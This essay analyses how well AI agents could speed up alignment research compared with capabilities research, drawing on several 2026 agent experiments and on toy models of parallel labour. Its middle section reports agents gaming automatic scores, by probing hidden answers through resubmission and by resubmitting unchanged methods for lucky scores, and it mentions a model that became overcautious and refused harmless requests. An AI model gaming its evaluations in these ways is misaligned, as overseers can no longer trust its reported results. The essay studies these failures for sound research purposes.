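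The methods transferred only partly to other settings. The best one also worked for checking answers to mathematics and programming problems. A second worked for mathematics but failed for programming, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code. Wen and colleagues then tried another of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which could have been noise. They suspect they applied the method badly, but the agents' success on the original task didn't guarantee success on the real problem it represents.

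### Five agents on each of ten failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to correct:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, where a model obeys a disguised harmful request
- prompt injection, where it obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading
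- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, or claims that a given source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. An agent would propose a training method, train the model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and send the trained model to a separate evaluator. A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, combined over three to five tests. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count. The agents shared their results and code on a forum and could see a leaderboard.

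On all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the researchers had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates its score.

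The number of attempts matters a lot in this comparison. The researchers supplied about four ideas per failure. If human and agent ideas were equally good on average and varied equally, the best of 150 agent ideas would still beat the best of four human ideas by about 1.6 standard deviations. Part of that advantage is real, since a laboratory that can score ideas automatically can try 150 and keep the best.

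### More time and more varied ideas

Chen and colleagues didn't test how team size affected results, but they recorded progress over time. On average, teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. In two longer experiments, teams of 12 agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in larger models. A score of 20 means, for example, that all ten behaviours improved by about a fifth of the possible amount.

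| Time | Best score, 32-billion-parameter model | Best score, 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| 3 days | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| 7 days | 21.6 | 38.7 |

On the larger model, none of the team's 112 submissions after its best one scored higher. More copies might have reached the same score sooner, but this result doesn't show that they would have exceeded it. The rules also limited the scores. One submission on the smaller model scored 48.0, but the evaluator rejected it because the model had started to refuse more harmless requests.

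Gains late in a search may also be smaller than the scores indicate. Chen and colleagues checked some methods with a separate audit, in which another AI model tries to provoke the bad behaviour and rates it from 1 to 10 (worst). For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 2.5, and the winner 2.1. For deception, the middle method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7. If this pattern is general, using extra copies to raise the top leaderboard score adds little real safety. But the audit covered only four methods for each of two failures, and Chen and colleagues treat whether the pattern holds as an open question.

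They also tested whether varied starting points help. For jailbreaks, they ran three types of team seven times each. The five agents on a team got no human idea, one shared human idea or a different human idea each. They found no benefit from either kind of guidance. The teams with five ideas began with more variety but lost it within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the runs, all three types had nearly settled on a single family of methods.

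This may not contradict the earlier result, because Wen and colleagues assigned loose directions, while Chen and colleagues gave agents finished proposals to try first. Those proposals are more like the specific ideas that worked badly in Wen and colleagues' development runs. Chen and colleagues' agents also used a newer model and started with a shared survey of the literature. Chen and colleagues have more evidence for their finding of no benefit, since Wen and colleagues describe only one team of each kind.

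Another test provides weak evidence that sharing results helps. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a team working on sycophancy, its score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. However, the score rose to 29.4% when they removed internet access and left the agents a saved literature survey. Each figure comes from one run, and scores from repeated runs differed by more than these gaps.

### Two questions without an automatic score

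In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question was about the structure of language models' personas and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect that the data a model analyses has changed from the expected data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for chips to answer each question, and it could delegate work to further agents. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

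The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised the choice of data and experiments and found that the conclusions went beyond the evidence.

In both runs, the agent gave up on promising ideas too early. On the persona question, it planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it tested one quickly, dropped the others and stopped exploring after five hours. On the other question, it abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work. Both runs left more than half of the budget for model use unspent, so more money alone would probably not have helped.

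The agents also had AI reviewers, and one of them never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. Its reviews included many of the faults that the human experts later found, but mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues can't say how accurate this reviewer was, because they had no good paper from the agents to test it on, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

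They repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in a setting that coordinates several agents. This time the agents spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, but their paper had many of the same faults. The result doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork, because the model and the surrounding software changed too.

Two papers are very little evidence. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they plan to test stronger models. Still, the agents failed in similar ways on both research questions, though only the one about personas is closely related to alignment. This fits the view that the lack of a clear score matters more than the field.

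### Why ranking results makes research easier to divide

An automatic score makes every agent's results comparable, so the team can build on the best ones without reading the failed attempts.

Without a score, people have to judge the agents' work, and they become the bottleneck, as they have in Anthropic's code review. Suppose one agent in a hundred writes a good paper, and an expert needs a day to judge each paper. Ten experts will then find one good paper every ten days on average, whether the laboratory runs a thousand agents or a million, so λ is zero.

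AI reviewers could read far more papers, but the benefit depends on their accuracy. If the correlation between a reviewer's ratings and true quality is c, a laboratory that keeps the highest-rated result gets only c times the gain it would get from the true best. The earlier formula for the best of N scores approximates the gain from the true best. The table gives more exact values for the gain over an average result, in standard deviations.

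| Copies | Perfect ranking (c = 1) | c = 0.6 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.92 | 1.46 |

If the ranking of results has a correlation of 0.3 with their true quality, a million copies achieve slightly less than ten copies whose results are ranked perfectly. A laboratory in that position would gain far more from a better way to judge results than from more agents.

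The table assumes that the reviewer's errors are random, and systematic errors could be worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated alignment research could look convincing and still contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. If a reviewer consistently overlooks one kind of error, a larger search is more likely to find a result that gets a high rating because of that error.

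Automatic scores have the same weakness. Wen and colleagues' agents found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. They worked out some hidden answers by changing one prediction, resubmitting and seeing whether the score rose. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so they could ignore the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those they resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. More copies would have more chances to get lucky or find a loophole, and a shared leaderboard could spread the loophole to the whole team.

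A score can also be accurate but too narrow. Chen and colleagues had three teams of eight agents each improve a model's result on a single test of harmful requests. Typical agents achieved 24% to 79% of the possible improvement on their own test, but the winning methods made almost no difference on average across three similar tests. The teams submitted hundreds of models for scoring, and a larger team would probably have wasted more work in the same way.

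Finally, agents need to get their scores quickly. With half an hour of training for each method, an agent can go through dozens of rounds in two days. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each test takes three days, a month allows only ten rounds. They therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. This is a prediction about future problems, and their experiments don't compare the two fields.

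### How to compare the two fields directly

None of these experiments tests the same team of agents, at several sizes, on matched problems from alignment and capabilities research. Chen and colleagues' system would be a good starting point for such a study. One group of agents could make a small model less sycophantic while another makes the same model better at school mathematics. Both groups would have the same tools and the same 30-minute limit on training per attempt.

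The researchers would first choose a target for each problem so that a single agent takes about the same time to reach each one, say 64 hours. They would then time teams of 4, 16 and 64 agents, giving every agent its own chip so that a shortage of computing power isn't mistaken for crowding. If 16 agents reach the mathematics target in 8 hours and the sycophancy target in 16 hours, λ is 0.75 for mathematics and 0.5 for sycophancy.

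Larger teams submit more attempts, so they get more lucky scores. To correct for this, the researchers would have to retrain each winning model and confirm the result on a hidden test. They would also have to run each team several times, because the differences between Chen and colleagues' single runs were often too small to interpret. Wen and colleagues' agents cost about $22 an hour. At that price, five runs of every team on both problems would cost at most $1.2 million, if no team ran for longer than 64 hours.

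A second pair of problems would have no automatic score. As in Kirgis and colleagues' study, the questions could come from unpublished papers, one on alignment and one on capabilities. The experts who grade the answers shouldn't know how many agents produced them. If λ is high for both automatically scored problems and low for both open-ended ones, the difference comes from automatic scoring. If alignment has the lower λ in both pairs, something else about alignment makes it harder to divide.

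The open-ended half would be much slower to run, because each answer can take an expert days to review. One pair of problems of each kind couldn't represent two fields, so the researchers would need to repeat the comparison with other problems. They would then need to know how much of each field's work has a usable score, which laboratories could estimate from their own project records.

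## What different penalties would mean for the speed of each field

Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 capabilities researchers and 100 alignment researchers. It then adds 200,000 AI copies, each as able and as fast as a human researcher, and puts 10% of them on alignment and the rest on capabilities. If the exponent λ is 0.6 for capabilities and 0.4 for alignment, capabilities research becomes about 23 times as fast and alignment research about 8 times as fast. If λ is 0.6 for both, alignment research becomes about 24 times as fast. These inputs are illustrative. The values of λ are within the range that economists and forecasters use, but nobody has measured λ for either field.

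### The two-field calculation

λ applies to the factor by which each workforce grows:

capabilities: (1,000 + 180,000) / 1,000 = 181, and 181^0.6 ≈ 22.6

alignment at λ = 0.4: (100 + 20,000) / 100 = 201, and 201^0.4 ≈ 8.3

alignment at λ = 0.6: 201^0.6 ≈ 24.1

These are the speeds just after the copies start work, before rising difficulty slows either field down.

The laboratory can change the result by moving copies between the fields. If a is the share of copies that work on alignment, and each field has its own λ, then:

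capabilities speedup = (1 + 200 · (1 − a))^λ

alignment speedup = (1 + 2,000 · a)^λ

If the exponents are equal, the speedups match when both workforces grow by the same factor. That requires 200 · (1 − a) = 2,000 · a, so a is 1/11, or about 9%. This is alignment's share of the original staff, and it doesn't depend on λ or on the number of copies. If the exponents are 0.6 and 0.4, trial and error gives a share of about half, where 101^0.6 and 1,001^0.4 are both about 16.

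*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that gives 50% of its computing power to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Safety gets one-eleventh of the research computing, which is also the break-even share for equal exponents. Gan also cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give superintelligence alignment 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and others for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These are shares of computing power or money, not of copies, so they can be compared with the break-even shares only roughly.

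| Share of copies on alignment | Capabilities, λ = 0.6 | Alignment, λ = 0.4 | Alignment, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 23 | 8 | 23 |
| 20% | 21 | 11 | 36 |
| 33% | 19 | 13 | 50 |
| 50% | 16 | 16 | 63 |

Raising alignment's share of the copies from 9% to 50% doubles the speed of alignment research at λ = 0.4 and slows capabilities research by less than a third. A severe penalty in alignment is therefore a poor reason to send the copies elsewhere. Starting from a 10% share, moving another 2,000 copies to alignment makes alignment research about 3.9% faster and capabilities research only 0.7% slower, because 2,000 copies are a tenth of the alignment workforce and about a hundredth of the capabilities workforce.

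### Other starting sizes and exponents

The next table changes one part of the example at a time. In every column but the last, 10% of the copies work on alignment. The last column gives the share of copies on alignment that would make the two speedups equal. Unless a row gives other values, λ is 0.6 for capabilities and 0.4 for alignment.

| Change to the example | Capabilities speedup | Alignment speedup | Break-even share |
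|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 8.3 | 50% |
| λ = 0.6 for both | 23 | 24 | 9% |
| λ = 0.4 for both | 8.0 | 8.3 | 9% |
| λ = 0.7 and 0.4 | 38 | 8.3 | 69% |
| λ = 0.6 and 0.2 | 23 | 2.9 | 94% |
| λ = 0.4 and 0.6 | 8.0 | 24 | 2% |
| 10 alignment researchers at the start | 23 | 21 | 12% |
| 4,000 capabilities and 600 alignment researchers at the start | 9.9 | 4.1 | 45% |
| 20 million copies | 357 | 53 | 85% |

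The difference between the exponents matters more than their size. Lowering both to 0.4 slows both fields but keeps them even with each other, while lowering only alignment's exponent to 0.2 means almost every copy would have to work on alignment to keep the fields even.

The speedup in the row with ten alignment researchers is larger only because the field was slower to begin with, so it doesn't mean that automation favours alignment. Ten people and 20,000 copies work at almost exactly the same pace as a hundred people and 20,000 copies. Equal speedups preserve whatever balance existed before automation, so if alignment research was already falling behind, it would keep falling behind.

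The starting figure comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. They were spread over many organisations, so a single laboratory would start with fewer.

The figure of about 20 million copies is an estimate for OpenAI from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They divide the number of tokens the company can generate in a day by the number a model uses for a researcher's day of work. Their range is 2 million to 200 million, assuming that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. With 20 million copies, a gap of 0.2 between the exponents makes capabilities research speed up almost seven times as much as alignment research. But Chan and colleagues warn that such growth models may not hold for extremely large amounts of labour.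 If either field has a ceiling on useful parallel work, it could reach that ceiling with far fewer than 20 million copies.

### Copies that also think faster

The calculations so far assume that the copies work at human speed. If they worked 50 times as fast and nothing else held them back, both fields would move a further 50 times as fast, because λ doesn't apply to serial speed. The ratio between the two fields' speeds would stay the same.

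Speed matters most for the long chunks in Soares's toy model, which adding researchers cannot shorten. A copy that works 50 times as fast as a person finishes a 25-year chunk in half a year if no step has to wait for an experiment or a person. If 1% of the chunk has to happen at normal speed, the chunk takes about nine months, and if 10% does, it takes almost three years. A small amount of waiting can remove most of the speedup, and much of alignment research involves training runs or human judgment.

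A laboratory that can trade copies for speed could also narrow the gap between the fields. If it replaces every 50 copies with one that is 50 times as fast, total labour stays the same, and it has 3,600 fast copies on capabilities and 400 on alignment. Excluding the original staff's contribution, capabilities research becomes about 108 times as fast as before and alignment research about 87 times. The ratio between the two speedups falls from 2.7 to 1.2 because λ now applies to much smaller workforces. In practice, running a model faster reduces the total output of the chips, so the laboratory would gain somewhat less than this.

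### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

A speedup of 50 or 100 is hard to judge, because nobody has seen a field accelerate that much. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question from the other direction. They ask how much progress an AI company would lose if its staff were slower, fewer and less able, and then use the answer to guess how much it would gain from the opposite change. They describe three imaginary companies:

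| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to today's leading companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

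NormalCorp resembles a future AI company. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI takes over its research, with 200,000 AI copies that each work 50 times as fast as a person. The 50-fold speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock and also accounts for better coordination, so the copies need not think 50 times as fast.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week, so the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp is worth a factor of at least 10. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp looks at least as large, so it should also be worth at least 10, and their best guess is about 20. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but expects little from automation has to explain why the two steps differ so much.

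One possible explanation is that crowding gets worse as a workforce grows. Greenblatt and Lifland try to allow for this by increasing staff 50-fold in the second step, compared with fivefold in the first. The two increases have about the same effect if the exponent λ is 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, since 5^0.7 is 3.1 and 50^0.3 is 3.2. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that the copies think differently enough from one another to find the best ideas.

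The participant who suggested that a thousand groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over was responding to this comparison, and thought 10 more likely than 20. The reply was that AutomatedCorp's advantage comes mainly from speed. At λ = 0.4, having 50 times as many workers is worth about as much as making the original workers five times as fast, far less than the 50-fold speedup the copies also bring. Even if the additional copies contributed nothing, each of the remaining 4,000 would still do 50 years of work in a year.

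This reply answers the objection about duplication, but crowding can't explain why the guess is as low as 20. At λ = 0.4, labour alone would give a speedup of about 240 (a factor of 50 from speed multiplied by 4.8 from numbers). The rest of the reduction comes from limited computing power. If labour and computing power have equal weight, as Davidson and Houlden assume, the speedup is about 15 at λ = 0.4 and 23 at λ = 0.6, before any allowance for greater ability. A guess of 20 is therefore in line with their formula, but neither figure comes from an experiment, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

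### Is the comparison symmetrical?

Another reader of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that SlowCorp would fail for a reason that doesn't apply to AutomatedCorp. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, and its week is too short for a normal training run. Today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips. If AI research had always had SlowCorp's ratio, developers would have designed training runs that finish in a day and automated much of the work of choosing settings. SlowCorp would then be much less handicapped, which implies a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp. The reader couldn't estimate how much smaller, because they found that world too hard to imagine.

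The balance between people and chips could also make the steps unequal. Greenblatt and Lifland compare it to growing wheat, where a farm loses most of its crop with a hundredth of its usual water but gains little from a hundred times as much. They doubt this matters much for AI, because the computing power for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and has kept producing progress.

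A critic answered that the number of experiments near the size of the largest models may limit progress, and that this number has not grown in the same way. Some methods that work on large models give no useful signal on small ones. The critic doubted, for example, that researchers could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2-sized models. AutomatedCorp might respond by aiming for a smaller final model, so that it could run many experiments close to full size. Greenblatt estimates that training with a thousandth of the computing power would sacrifice a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which fast copies might make up.

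Greenblatt and Lifland defend the symmetry by imagining aliens whose best researchers are like SlowCorp's staff. These aliens could make the same comparison, with NormalCorp as the automated company. Human researchers are in the same position as the aliens unless they have some reason to think that returns to better labour happen to run out at the human level. Chan and colleagues argue similarly that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed.

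The argument is a good reason not to assume the speedup would be negligible. It is weaker support for any particular estimate of its size, because it replaces one quantity nobody has measured with another.

People who work on AI models don't agree on a number either. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, whom the interviewers knew through their own networks. All five considered the scenario that Davidson and Houlden also used, with 30 copies of each employee thinking 30 times as fast. One expected three years of progress to take two, a speedup of 1.5, but also expected 30 years of progress to take ten. Another expected 60 years of progress in three, a speedup of 20. They all considered the same number of copies, so the wide range reflects disagreement about how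 much the copies could learn from limited experiments by thinking better, and how well so many copies could divide the work. One interviewee warned that the copies might mostly create code for each other to review.

### Computing power can reverse the order

The two-field calculation leaves out computing power, and including it could change which field gains more. If capabilities research depends equally on labour and computing power, and the computing power available for its experiments stays fixed, its speedup from 180,000 copies at human speed falls from 23 to about 4.8, the square root of 23. Purely theoretical alignment research needs hardly any experiments, so it would keep its full speedup of 8.3 despite its lower λ.

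Faster copies would widen the difference. With copies that work 50 times as fast, the same assumptions give a speedup of 34 for capabilities and 417 for alignment theory. The figure for alignment theory is unrealistic, since people would need to judge the theories and some would need testing. But the comparison shows that a low λ and a heavy dependence on chips are separate handicaps, so the field with the lower λ needn't be the slower one. Empirical alignment research on large models would have both handicaps.

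The calculation also assumes that copies are as good at alignment as at capabilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate because progress is harder to measure, and developers can more easily train AI systems on work they can score. If each copy working on alignment did only a fifth as much as a human researcher, the 20,000 copies would count as 4,000, and the speedup would fall from 8.3 to 4.4. This treats lower ability as a smaller headcount, which would be wrong if copies couldn't do some essential part of the work at all.

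Useful copies may also arrive in one field before the other. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that automation will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for most areas of safety research. The forecast is highly uncertain. It scores five areas of each kind on factors such as how much companies want to automate them, then combines the scores using weights the forecaster chose. Even a short delay could matter a lot, because capabilities research at 23 times its old pace would make more than 11 years' worth of progress in six months.

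### Relative speed and a fixed requirement

Alignment research could be slower than capabilities research and still succeed, or keep pace and still fail, because it may need to finish a certain amount of work before a deadline. Suppose that, at its old pace, capabilities research is ten years away from an AI that would be dangerous without better alignment methods. The amount of alignment progress by then, in years at its own old pace, is:

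10 × alignment speedup / capabilities speedup

In the original example, the dangerous AI arrives after about five months. By then, alignment research has made about 3.7 years' worth of progress if its λ is 0.4, or 10.7 years' worth if its λ is 0.6. Nobody knows how much progress the problem requires, but the difference between these two values of λ affects the outcome only if the requirement falls between those amounts. If the problem requires five years' worth, for example, only the higher λ is enough.

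When work consists of long chains, whether it meets the deadline depends on how long the chains take. In Soares's example, unaligned AI is 26 years away and the longest alignment chunks take 25. If capabilities research speeds up 34-fold, as in the example with limited computing power, the 26 years shrink to a little over nine months. Copies that work 50 times as fast could finish the chunks in six months, but they would be late if much more than 1% of each chunk had to happen at normal speed. In this example, a small amount of waiting in alignment research matters more than any plausible value of its λ.

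A laboratory could also move the deadline. According to *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, developers have to either be fast enough at extending the range of AI they can make safe, or hold back the capability frontier until it is safe to go on. A particular concern in the talk is a situation in which AI does capabilities research while humans still do the safety research. In the two-field example, putting all the copies on capabilities would leave alignment researchers only about five months, in which they would do five months' worth of work.

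*Some thoughts on automating alignment research* considers a cautious group of developers that leads its rivals by some months, pauses capabilities work when further progress becomes too dangerous, and moves its AI systems to alignment. It estimates that each month of lead would then be worth 15 months of work by 15,000 human researchers. That equals 2,250 months of work by the original team of a hundred if only total labour counts, but about 111 months, or a little over nine years, at λ = 0.4. A 25-year chunk of serial work would still need a lead of 20 months, however many copies the group ran.

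The essay's estimate is very rough because it rests on a conversion from AI output to human research time that the essay describes as more or less made up. The group also has to prevent leaks and theft, either of which could end its lead. And if the methods depend on human supervision, the number and speed of the supervisors could drastically limit what the copies achieve.

Alignment research may not have a single threshold for success. In Gan's model, safety knowledge gradually lowers the probability of catastrophe at every later moment, so incomplete progress still helps and early progress helps most. Slower capabilities research gives this knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also exposes society to the risks of each level for longer. In a scenario where full speed brings a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety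 early on reduces that chance to 51%. Gan treats these figures as results of assumed scenarios, not estimates of the real risk.

If early progress is valuable, a low λ strengthens the case for spreading alignment work over a longer period. At λ = 0.4, adding 20,000 copies to the team of a hundred for one year produces about 8 years' worth of progress. Adding 2,000 copies for ten years uses the same AI labour but produces about 34 years' worth, ten of which the team would have produced without them.
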